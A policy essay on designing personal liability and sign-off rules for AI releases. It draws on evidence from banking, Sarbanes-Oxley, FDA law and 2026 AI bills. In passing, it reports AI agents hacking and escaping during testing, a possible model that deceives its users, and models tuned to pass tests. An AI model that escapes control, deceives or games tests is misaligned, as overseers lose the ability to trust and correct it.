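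The effect was strongest where the wife came from a wealthy family, as expected if the amount of protected money mattered. That pattern is hard to explain by age, although bankers who married later were also younger, and younger bankers may take more risks. If exposed bankers had been refusing sound loans, their protected colleagues should have financed more growth, but the study found no evidence that the protection increased capital investment in the surrounding county.

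A second study supports this, although it concerns all of a bank's shareholders rather than its managers. In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighbouring American states during the Great Depression. Banks whose shareholders could lose only their shares had a 29 percent higher rate of distress than banks whose shareholders could owe money beyond that.

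These bankers were liable for the outcome even if nobody proved they had been careless. Their potential losses were large relative to the bank, and a bank failure was obvious. A catastrophic AI release might meet neither of these last two conditions, so the banking evidence is a good guide to liability for visible failures of moderate size but a poor one for catastrophes.

### Signing the accounts

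Congress tried a different kind of personal liability in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company must sign a certificate with each annual and quarterly report, stating that they have reviewed the report, that it contains no untrue statement as far as they know, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if they do so wilfully.

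The signer vouches for the record, not the wisdom of the company's decisions. An AI equivalent would be an executive certifying that a model's test report is accurate and complete, without promising that the model is safe.

Accounting did become more honest in one respect. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) compared two ways managers make a company's profits look better. Managers can adjust estimates in the accounts, such as how many customers will fail to pay, or change the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts just before the quarter ends. Adjusting estimates had been growing more common until the act passed, but then declined while changes to the business increased. In a survey of about 400 financial executives, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) found that 80 percent would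 cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target. The certificate does not cover these cuts, because the accounts report them truthfully.

AI executives might respond in the same way. If they had to certify the tests for a public release, they would have a reason to move risky work outside the certificate's scope, for example to models that only their own staff use.

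The act may also have made companies more timid. *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) compared American companies with British and Canadian ones before and after 2002. Relative to the others, the American companies cut investment and research and held more cash. But the act also strengthened independent directors and required expensive checks on internal controls, so personal certification may explain only a small part of the change. The study also doesn't show whether companies gave up good projects or reckless ones.

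Prosecutions under the act show who is easiest to convict. At HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, all five people who had been chief financial officer pleaded guilty. Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive charged with false certification, blamed them for the fraud, and a jury acquitted him on every count in 2005.

### One senior manager for each risk

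Britain tried to stop senior people from escaping in this way. After the bank HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008, regulators initially punished only one of its executives, Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending. A parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had hidden behind collective decisions. Since March 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required each bank to give its regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The government dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove they had taken such steps, so regulators have to prove that the manager failed to.

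The failure of a computer migration at the bank TSB closely resembles a bad sign-off on an AI system. In April 2018 TSB moved 5.2 million customers to a new platform, which a sister company had built and was to run. Many customers could not use their accounts, and service did not return to normal until December. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and it paid another £32.7 million in compensation. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank had good enough evidence that the sister company was ready. The fine was for this lapse rather than the failure itself, so another manager could have avoided it by asking harder questions.

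Officials have mostly evaluated the regime by asking the people in it. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 review, about 95 percent of firms said it had a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms were answering their own regulator and the review had no comparison group. The review also did not measure whether banks took better risks. In July 2025 the government proposed changes meant to halve the regime's administrative burden. Firms had complained about paperwork and slow approvals of new managers, which suggests they found the regime more tiresome than frightening.

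The regime already applies to AI that banks and insurers use. Regulators considered requiring each firm to name a separate manager for AI, but most respondents to their consultation opposed it. The manager in charge of a business area therefore answers for the AI in that area, as Noon (2026) explains in *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*. For example, the head of retail lending has to show that she took reasonable steps to oversee the model that scores loan applications, even if nobody told her it was her job. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects from senior managers about harm from AI.

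The liability falls on the buyer. The head of lending can lose her career over a model she can't inspect, while the executive who released it faces no similar rule. Abarca's case suggests that a manager in her position should demand evidence from the supplier. If enough banks did, developers would have a commercial reason to produce it.

### Guilty without intent

American food and drug law goes further. Joseph Dotterweich ran a small company in Buffalo that repackaged other manufacturers' drugs. When it shipped some that were mislabelled or too weak, prosecutors charged him along with the company. They did not have to prove that he knew about the problems, and a jury convicted him. He paid a $500 fine. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction 5–4 in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), reasoning that the law could place the burden on someone "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible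 relation to a public danger".

In *United States v. Park* (1975) the court applied the rule to John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him about them, and found more when they returned. Park, who was fined $250, said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted. The court held that an executive with the authority to prevent or correct a violation has a duty to do so, and can escape conviction only by showing that he was powerless to do it.

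Modern penalties can be far harsher. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty because the company had misled doctors about the painkiller OxyContin. They paid $34.5 million between them, and the government barred them from work connected with federal health programmes for 12 years. In 2015 a judge sentenced Jack and Peter DeCoster to three months in jail over a salmonella outbreak that they had not known about when their company sold the eggs.

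In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Giorgos Tsetis (2026) describes his personal exposure as co-founder of a company that sells hair-growth supplements, which fall under the same law. He writes that he used a safety checklist to decide what to test, while personal exposure made him worry about what the checklist left out and made sure problems reached him early. That benefit is plausible, but this is one successful founder's account, and Tsetis now invests in Anthropic and xAI, which might benefit if the public trusted AI companies more. Prosecutors also seldom use the doctrine, so an ordinary executive's expected penalty is small.

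### What people have proposed for AI executives

Tsetis wants a narrower rule for AI than the one he worked under. He would punish only leaders who release a system they know poses serious risks, underfund or ignore their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public. In *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, the economist Dean Baker argues that existing criminal law is sufficient and that prosecutors should use it (Baker, 2026).

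Prosecuting a company under existing law for its agents' hacking would be hard. The main American statute against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack anyone. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, as saying he would not look to the statute as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, answered that a company can plead ignorance only the first time, because after the third or fourth incident it knows what its agents can do.

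On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change the statute. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that they had introduced the bill, whereas *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) described it as planned. According to 葉's summary, people who operate an AI agent would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew it would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and they had not put reasonable safeguards in place.

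Leading developers test their models' hacking skills, so they could hardly claim not to know about them. A case against one would therefore depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. That resembles the British test, but the penalty could be prison.

The bill, as these reports describe it, applies to operators and developers and does not single out the executive who approved a release, so it is less clear which person would go to prison. But Murphy said that executives could go to jail, and Targeted News Service carried his press release under a headline about "Prison Time" for developers. To jail an executive, prosecutors would have to connect that person to the missing safeguards, and a signed approval would be the obvious evidence. Executives might respond by reading the file more carefully or by having a committee approve the release.

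The Hugging Face attack also shows why a rule covering only releases would be too narrow. The agents escaped during testing, before anyone had to decide whether to release them, so under such a rule no signer would have had to answer for the incident.

At a hearing Hawley held the day before the announcement, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability for AI developers in cases of serious injury or death, which would make them pay even if they had been careful. Other Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). That worry is a reason to count the benefits of release properly, but it doesn't justify shielding the people who release models from losses that everyone else faces.

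The White House preferred a promise, which AI executives signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and board-level oversight of safety. President Trump called it "morally binding", but an executive who broke it would risk blame only if somebody found out.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) mainly binds companies, and it doesn't require a named officer to sign for a release. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how they review risks before deploying a model. If they don't, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation from the company, which is less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the approach leaves companies to design their own safety practices, requires them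 to disclose evidence, and gives the government ways to check it.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to a personal sign-off. One version would have required a chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify the company's compliance each year under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed the perjury penalty in August 2024 after industry objections, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

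SB 53 does make it harder for executives to say they didn't know about a danger. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and must pass those reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. If a future law punished people for ignoring warnings, the quarterly reports would show who had received the warnings.

Most other proposals also target companies. In the House, Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Australia is considering making it a crime for an AI company not to take reasonable precautions against harm by its models, Dynamic Business reported in November in *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. Neither proposal would necessarily change what an individual signer stands to lose, although a company that expects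 a large fine may discipline or replace the person who exposed it to one.

### Scapegoats, insurers and missing records

Opponents of personal liability worry that companies will have somebody expendable sign. HealthSouth's finance chiefs pleaded guilty while their boss went free, and Abarca paid a fine for a migration that TSB's whole board had approved. Supporters can answer that the law should choose the signer. *Park* held a company president responsible for a warehouse he did not run, and the British regime fixes each manager's responsibilities before anything goes wrong. Both approaches work only if the named person can stop a release. At OpenAI the chief executive may designate somebody else to decide, so a law that punished "the person who decided" would give the company a reason to do so.

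Insurance is a stronger objection. Companies usually promise to pay their executives' legal bills and damages, and buy insurance for the rest. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, found only 13 cases in about 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies paid anything out of their own pockets. Insurers could in theory make up for this by inspecting the companies they cover and charging careless ones more. But Baker and Griffith (2010), who interviewed people in the industry for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct*, found that insurers did almost nothing to monitor their clients.

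Lawmakers can respond with penalties that signers must bear themselves. Britain's financial regulators forbid firms to pay or insure their employees' regulatory fines. Nobody can insure against a prison sentence or a ban from the industry, and a ban could cost an AI executive far more than a fine. These penalties are still limited by what one person can lose, and courts will rightly demand strong proof before imposing them.

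Liability might also discourage staff from putting warnings in writing, because a written warning is potential evidence if a prosecutor has to prove that an executive knew about a danger. Staff may raise problems by telephone instead, which would leave the next signer with fewer records and make accidents harder to investigate. How serious this is depends on the legal test. Under the British test of reasonable steps, a manager needs records to defend herself, so she has a reason to ask for them. A rule that covers what an executive should have known, as the Hawley-Murphy bill does for developers, also makes ignorance a weaker defense.

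Neither test fully solves the problem of studies that are never run. An executive who suspects a model might deceive its users can decline to pay for the study that would confirm it, then sign a file that accurately reports all the existing evidence. A prosecutor could argue that a reasonable developer would have run the study, but only if other developers already run such studies or a regulator requires them.

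## Choosing the terms of a sign-off

Personal penalties do little if an organisation can find another signer, as Thiokol did, or if the signature doesn't cover studies that were never run. Whoever designs the sign-off can set who may sign, what the signature covers, the rules for refusing, and what happens when nobody decides. The best choice on one term often depends on the others.

### Who signs

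Candidates differ in what they know and in which complaints reach them.

| Signer | Why choose them | Likely failure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical expert | Can judge the test report | Gets blame for failures and none for delay, so refuses too much | Orders tests whose results never change the decision |
| Line manager | Knows what the work loses without the system | Defends a project they already support | Rates the remaining risk "low" for nearly every system |
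| Political appointee | Answers to elected leaders for value judgements | Signs what a superior has already announced | Overrules experts without written reasons |
| Committee | Pools several people's knowledge | Nobody reads the file closely | Approves everything unanimously |

In a public agency, the line manager is often the best signer because, like the director of claims, she hears complaints about both errors. The head of product at an AI company hears mostly from people who want the release, so a company needs a signer whose pay and promotion don't depend on launches.

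Committees look safer than they are because no single member has much reason to read the file. If four members of a five-person committee each independently approve nine files in ten, the fifth vote decides the outcome only about 5 percent of the time. Five members who independently judge a file, each with an 80 percent chance of being correct, reach the right majority decision 94 percent of the time. But members who skip the file and follow the chair are right only as often as the chair is. It is better for members to write down their own views before they meet and for one named person to decide. OpenAI's framework comes close to this.

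Whoever signs must be able to refuse. The rules should name the signer before the project starts, and any refusal should stay in the file so that anyone who signs instead has to answer it in writing. The signer also needs some protection from dismissal for refusing. A change of signer after the file is complete is the clearest sign that a team has looked for someone who would approve.

### What the signer answers for

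A signer can answer for how the system turns out, for following a procedure, or for the truth of a statement. Psychologists have mostly favoured procedure. The conditions for useful accountability that Tetlock gave Beck draw on his and Jennifer Lerner's 1999 review of the experiments. They add in the review that the audience should be well informed and should ask how people reached a judgement rather than whether they reached a particular result.

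Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, doubted that this holds outside the laboratory. Most earlier experiments lasted a single session and used tasks whose answers the experimenters already knew. Tetlock, a co-author, and his colleagues instead ran a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 people and 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

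In the main comparison, the researchers gave everyone the same training and randomly assigned what each person would answer for. One group answered only for accuracy. Another got a monthly process score, half based on habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half on other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning. A third group answered equally for both. The error score runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2, and always answering "50 percent" to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

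| What forecasters answered for | Error of the group's average forecast | Readers who changed their forecast after seeing a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The accuracy group's lead over the process group grew during the tournament, as expected if its forecasters were learning from results. The lead was small for individual forecasters, as opposed to group averages. People accountable for both accuracy and process were individually about as accurate as the accuracy group and explained themselves nearly as persuasively as the process group, which is a good reason to combine the two. A separate group with no accountability scored 0.41, against 0.28 for a comparable group accountable for accuracy. This is weaker evidence because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the unaccountable group.

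Signers risk more than the forecasters did and have fewer results to learn from. The forecasters risked only a score and a ranking, and they got results on about three questions a month. Suppose a careful signer's approvals fail 2 percent of the time and a careless one's fail 6 percent. After ten approvals, 54 percent of careless signers would have had no failures, and 18 percent of careful ones would have had at least one. Punishing signers for outcomes would therefore often punish bad luck.

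Outcomes are still useful as feedback. The director could record her estimate of the chance that the tool misreads the new form, and the agency could later score it as the tournament did. If she says 30 percent and the tool works, her error is 0.18. If she had said 5 percent, it would have been 0.005. This scoring penalizes exaggerated fear, which a penalty for failure never does. Systems she refuses produce no outcome to score, so she should also forecast test results, which will be available whatever she decides.

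A weakness of holding signers accountable for procedure is that they can safely excuse a decision by pointing to standard practice. Chang and colleagues note that people held accountable for process tend to conform for this reason. One sign of this is that review files keep growing while reviewers make fewer and fewer changes to the systems.

Holding signers responsible for the truth of a statement works even when harm is rare or years away, because an inspector can check the statement right away. The likely failure is a true statement that omits what matters, for example because the company never ran a study that might produce unwelcome results. Requiring answers to a fixed set of questions helps, especially if one asks what the team did not test and why, so that the team has to disclose gaps. If every file gives the same answers, people are copying them.

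Most signers should therefore face legal consequences for false statements and skipped duties, while outcomes should count toward a score that carries no legal penalty.

### How much fault, and who pays

Under strict liability, a signer pays whenever the system fails. Under negligence, she pays if she took less care than a reasonable person would have, and under gross negligence only if she fell far short of that. Because courts make mistakes, a careful signer runs some risk under either fault standard.

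Suppose the cautious official's penalty of 99 is 9 in blame, which no statute can abolish, and 90 in legal liability. Her stake in approving is 1, and the right threshold is 10 percent. This table uses invented chances of having to pay.

| Standard | Careful signer pays after | Her expected penalty | Her threshold | Careless signer's expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Every failure | 99 | 1% | 99 |
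| Negligence | One failure in 5 | 27 | 3.6% | 81 (pays after 4 in 5) |
| Gross negligence | One failure in 50 | 10.8 | 8.5% | 27 (pays after 1 in 5) |
| No liability | No failure | 9 | 10% | 9 |

Strict liability still rewards care somewhat, because careful signers have fewer failures. A negligence standard rewards it more directly, since after a failure the careless signer expects to lose three times as much as the careful one. But it leaves the careful signer almost three times too strict. A gross negligence standard still makes the careless signer expect to lose more, and it brings the careful signer close to the right threshold for approval, so it suits officials who gain little from approving. It fails if nobody can tell what counts as gross negligence, as happened in Brazil, so the law should list the duties whose breach qualifies.

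Strict liability fits companies better. A company that collected all the benefit and paid for all the harm would have the same threshold as the public, and nobody would have to prove what its staff knew. In practice, users keep much of the benefit. If the company collects only 5 of the 10 but pays for all 90 of the harm, its threshold is 5.3 percent instead of 10, which is too strict. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

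An employer's indemnity should match the fault standard. An agency can promise to pay damages and legal bills for an official who signed honestly and followed the listed duties, and refuse to pay for one who lied. An indemnity that covers everything cancels the liability. If an employer has never refused a claim, its indemnity probably covers everything.

In comments on California's AI policy published by the legal research institute LawAI (2025), Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold argued that insurance complements clear liability but does not replace it. Insurers set premiums by what a client might have to pay, so where the law holds nobody liable, a policy is cheap however dangerous the model is. Insurance also doesn't make anyone more careful if the insurer never asks for the test report.

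A designer can also reduce what an executive gains from shipping the model. The executive with a stake of 50 and a penalty of 50 would reach the right 10 percent threshold if the stake fell to about 5.6. A company can lower the stake by paying its signer the same whether or not the model ships. The stake can be cut almost to zero, whereas raising the penalty stops working once it exceeds what the signer owns. Some stake will remain even without a bonus, because the signer still cares about colleagues' approval and the value of shares they already own.

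None of these terms makes one person's loss grow with the size of a catastrophe. Company liability raises the maximum loss from a person's assets to a corporation's, but a bankrupt company stops paying too. For harms beyond that limit, the law needs rules that no signature can override, such as a ban on publishing the weights of a model that fails a specified weapons test. Such rules work only if developers can't tune the model to the test, so regulators should worry when scores cluster just inside the passing threshold.

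Outside reviewers can improve the signer's estimate of the danger, although they don't change her incentives. Their own incentives matter too, especially now that the White House has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Hashim and colleagues report. Anthropic drafted a federal AI bill, which Politico published in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let a developer pay its own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would certify themselves. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". That would be the same shopping for leniency that Carroll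 found among military authorizing officials. A regulator could license the evaluators or choose one for each developer, and should ask questions when a developer changes evaluators after a critical report.

### Making refusal answerable

Most sign-off rules describe what an approver must do but don't provide for reviewing a refusal. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get US approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic then blocked the models for all users, and the Cato Institute complained that the government had given no public explanation. The order may have been justified, but without reasons, neither the company nor its customers could judge whether it was, or know what evidence would get it reversed.

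Written reasons should therefore include an estimate of the danger and the evidence that would change the decision. An official who can't name such evidence is not waiting for information. A stock phrase repeated across refusals shows that the requirement has become a formality.

Deadlines should allow the short extension that the drug record supports, for one specific open question. If there is still no decision when the extension ends, the file should go to a superior instead of being approved or refused automatically.

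Only disappointed applicants appeal, so appeals have the bias that Prendergast modelled. They push an official towards approving unless reviewers also check a share of approvals or bad systems fail conspicuously enough to expose her mistakes.

Ordering one more test is usually the easiest way to avoid deciding, and requiring a second signer can make that harder. If the director wants a delay of more than a few weeks, someone responsible for the approval queue should have to agree in writing, and the request should specify which test result would lead the director to refuse approval. The risk is that the second signer agrees to every delay, which is easy to check by counting how many requests were turned down.

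Crediting officials for good approvals gives them more reason to approve. The credit has to depend on how well the system later works, because credit for approving quickly rewards bad approvals as much as good ones. Credit can also easily make officials too willing to approve, which is the risk in any scheme that mainly punishes inaction, such as Italy's 2020 rule or the Pentagon's drive against "blockers".

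### What happens when nobody acts

Prior approval keeps a system off the market until an official signs, while a power to object lets the company release it unless an official stops it. A frightened official who does nothing therefore blocks the system under the first rule and allows its release under the second.

Under prior approval, the cautious official has a stake of 1 and a penalty of 99, so by the private rule she accepts a 1 percent chance of failure. Suppose the law instead gives her only a power to object. If she blocks a good model, the developer sues and tells the press, so her stake, the blame for a wrongful refusal, rises to 20. If she stays silent and the model fails, the public blames the company first, so her penalty falls to 20. She now lets a model through unless the chance that it is bad exceeds 50 percent. A lawsuit would also be unpleasant when she is right to block.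 The rule leaves this out, and it would make her laxer still.

However, an official who stays silent can still be blamed, as Katherine Archuleta was at the Office of Personnel Management. A determined official can also turn a power to object into something like a power of prior approval, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. The bias towards release is strongest when harm is slow or hard to trace and the official received no warning.

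Congress is now choosing between these defaults for the most capable AI models.

| Proposal in 2026 | If officials do nothing | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | The model stays unreleased | Approval |
| SAFE AI Act (House discussion draft) | The company may release a model that meets federal standards | An order from the commerce secretary |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | The company may release | A federal order blocking the model |
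| Senate negotiators' draft | The company may release | A federal order, which the company can challenge in court |
| Anthropic's draft | The company may release | A court order that the Commerce Department must win |

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the work on the Senate draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would have given developers a duty to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, though no text had been published. The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). That power could partly correct the bias, because an official who has received a weak answer can't later say she didn't know. But an official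 who never asks has no weak answer on record. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Anthropic's draft leans further towards release. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to show a federal court a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. If the department brought cases against half of the models it should stop and won 60 percent of those cases, it would keep only 30 percent of the dangerous models off the market.

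The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available, as Hashim reports. This is slightly overstated, because the judge would reach this step only after accepting that a serious risk exists. But the judge would weigh the full benefit of the model and check only whether its potential harm passes a threshold, so a model that might kill 60 people would be treated the same as one that might kill 60 million. If judges took the word "imminent" to mean "more likely than not", the probability threshold would be 50 percent, when for the gravest harms it should be a small fraction of 1 percent.

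Anthropic can partly answer this by pointing to the June order, which showed that an administration can cut off a company's models without explaining itself. A court hearing would force the government to give reasons. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft left out some things the company wants in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The draft also requires evaluators to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, and an official who ignored such a warning would be easy to blame. Even so, the draft guards against wrongful refusal much more carefully than against wrongful approval, and Anthropic, which wrote it, would benefit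 from that.

The administration already runs something like prior approval. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes it as a de facto licensing system under a framework the government has not published, so it is unclear even which models the framework covers. Schiff's bill would in effect put this practice into law. An unpublished rule has the drawbacks of both defaults, since a company can't tell which official has to act or by when, and the public can't tell whether any official acted.

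The better default depends on whether anyone can undo the release. Prior approval suits published weights and models that could do most of their damage at once, because an objection would come too late. A power to object suits systems that the company can switch off, provided the official has enough staff to review them. An emergency power to stop a running model is useful under either rule. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House proposal to give the Department of Homeland Security this power. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary would get a similar power almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. Signs of trouble include a growing queue under prior approval and, under a power to object, a long run without objections or objections that come only after a newspaper story.

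### Signing in stages

Staged approval limits how much harm each signature can do, but it reduces the signer's fear only if blame shrinks with the size of the stage. Suppose a failed pilot on a tenth of users brings the cautious official a tenth of her usual penalty, while the credit for starting it stays at 1. Her threshold rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. But a newspaper can run a story about a single victim, and if the failed pilot brings half the usual penalty, her threshold rises only to about 2 percent. An agency can help by announcing in advance that the pilot is a test and that stopping it would count as a good result.

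Each added stage is also another chance to refuse. If a good system has a 90 percent chance of getting each of four signatures, it has only a 66 percent chance of getting all four. Two stages are enough for most tools. A different person should sign for the second, because whoever started the pilot has a reason to defend that decision. A pilot can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, so the permission should expire on a fixed date. If pilots keep running after that date, the stages no longer control what stays in use.

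### Terms for the claims tool

The benefits agency could write its sign-off like this:

1. The director of claims signs. Anyone who signs in her place must first answer her written objections.
2. She states that the test report is accurate and complete as far as she knows, that the test claims came in before the new form, and that 14 of the 20 badly ranked urgent claims were handwritten. She also records her estimate of the chance that the tool misreads the form.
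3. The agency pays any damages and her legal costs unless she knowingly signed a false statement or skipped a duty on this list.
4. The tool ranks a tenth of claims for eight weeks. Staff read every claim it puts in the bottom fifth and move the urgent ones up.
5. If staff find more than ten urgent claims there, the agency switches the tool off.
6. The deputy head of the agency decides on the full launch within two weeks of the pilot's end. Without that signature the tool stops. After a full launch, the weekly checks continue.
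7. Anyone who has waited twelve weeks gets an advance payment.
8. If the director refuses, or postpones the pilot for more than four weeks, she publishes her reasons, the evidence that would change her mind and the number of urgent claimants waiting. A postponement also needs the signature of the official responsible for waiting times.
9. After a year the agency publishes what happened to waiting times.

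The pilot would cover about 770 claims, of which about 62 would be urgent. Staff would read about 19 bottom-ranked claims a week. If the tool works as it did in the test, they should find about three urgent claims over the eight weeks. If it misreads the form as badly as the director fears, they should find about 31. A limit of ten clearly separates the two cases. Preparing a fresh test would take four months and use up a third of the year's benefit, whereas the pilot would use up about 14 percent and run on the new form.

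To recompute the director's threshold, suppose she starts with the cautious official's stake of 1 and penalty of 99. The public's threshold is the one calculated earlier with the heavier weight on long waits.

| Terms in force | Public's threshold | Director's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original file, with strict liability | 6.5% | 1% |
| Weekly checks that would catch a bad tool in eight weeks | 31% | 1% |
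| Liability only for lies and skipped duties | 31% | 8.5% |
| Refusals answerable and results published | 31% | 31% |
| Pilot on a tenth of claims | 80% | 42% |

The checks alone make the tool much safer but leave her as timid as before. The third row uses the gross negligence figures, which cut her expected penalty to 10.8. The fourth assumes that the duty to explain a refusal and the prospect of a good one-year report raise her stake from 1 to about 4.9, the value needed to match the public's 31 percent. In the last row, her blame for a failure falls from 9 to 5 because staff would find the misplaced claims and move them up. The figures leave out the advance payment, which would raise the public's threshold further.

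Nobody can measure a director's stake precisely, and her approval threshold is sensitive to blame. If a failed full launch would bring her 30 in blame instead of 9, her threshold for it would be 13 percent. But if estimates of the danger range from 2 to 30 percent, she can sign for the pilot even if she believes the highest one.

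## Checking whether a sign-off regime errs too far either way

If no approved system fails in a year, the signers may have judged well, or they may have refused everything that looked risky. Suppose an office receives 200 systems, half with a 1 percent chance of failing and half with a 5 percent chance, and should approve any with less than a 10 percent chance. A signer who approves only the safer half can expect one failure in 100 approvals. A colleague who approves all 200 makes the right decision every time but can expect six failures, three times the rate per approval.

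Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. A group's average result depends on its mix of cases as well as on the standard the decision-maker applied. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain that a bank can hold two groups of borrowers to the same standard and still see different repayment rates if one group contains more very safe borrowers. They developed a test that estimates the standard and the mix of risks together. When they applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, they found that simple comparisons of averages can mislead in practice.

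An auditor should examine decisions close to the approval threshold. If a signer correctly applies a 10 percent failure threshold, even her weakest approvals should fail less than 10 percent of the time, and systems she refused should fail more often than that if they are deployed elsewhere. When thresholds differ, the auditor has to compare the failure rate of each group of systems with that group's threshold.

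### Record every request

Examining borderline cases requires a log of every request, including those that never reached a decision. Each entry needs the date the file was complete, the signer, the system's version, the estimated chance of failure, and the decision with its reasons. If a signer informally warns teams that she will refuse and they withdraw, her record shows no refusals. Repeated requests for further tests have the same effect. The log should therefore show withdrawals and long delays as well as refusals.

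Drug regulation has the best public example of such a log. When the FDA won't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the deficiencies. In September 2025 the FDA promised to publish new letters promptly and released 89 older ones for pending or withdrawn applications. It suspended publication in April 2026 after an unnamed company petitioned against it, then released 14 more letters in July (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*, 2026). The disclosures appeared to have stopped again in November (Liu, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, 2026), but two letters from that month are now on the agency's website (Hobbs, *Watchdog Wednesday*, 2026).

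One of the two letters went to Summit Therapeutics about a lung cancer drug. The company said the FDA wanted proof that patients lived longer, and pointed out that no approved treatment for the same patients had provided such proof. Outsiders can now compare this complaint of over-caution with the agency's own reasons. The law should require publication, because a log that officials can pause whenever a company objects is a weak basis for an audit.

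### Find the weakest approvals

Whoever picks out the weakest approvals must not know which ones failed, or hindsight will bias the choice. The signer's own risk estimates are a poor guide, because a signer who misjudges risk will also misjudge which of her approvals were weak. Instead, a small panel can rank the old files with the results removed.

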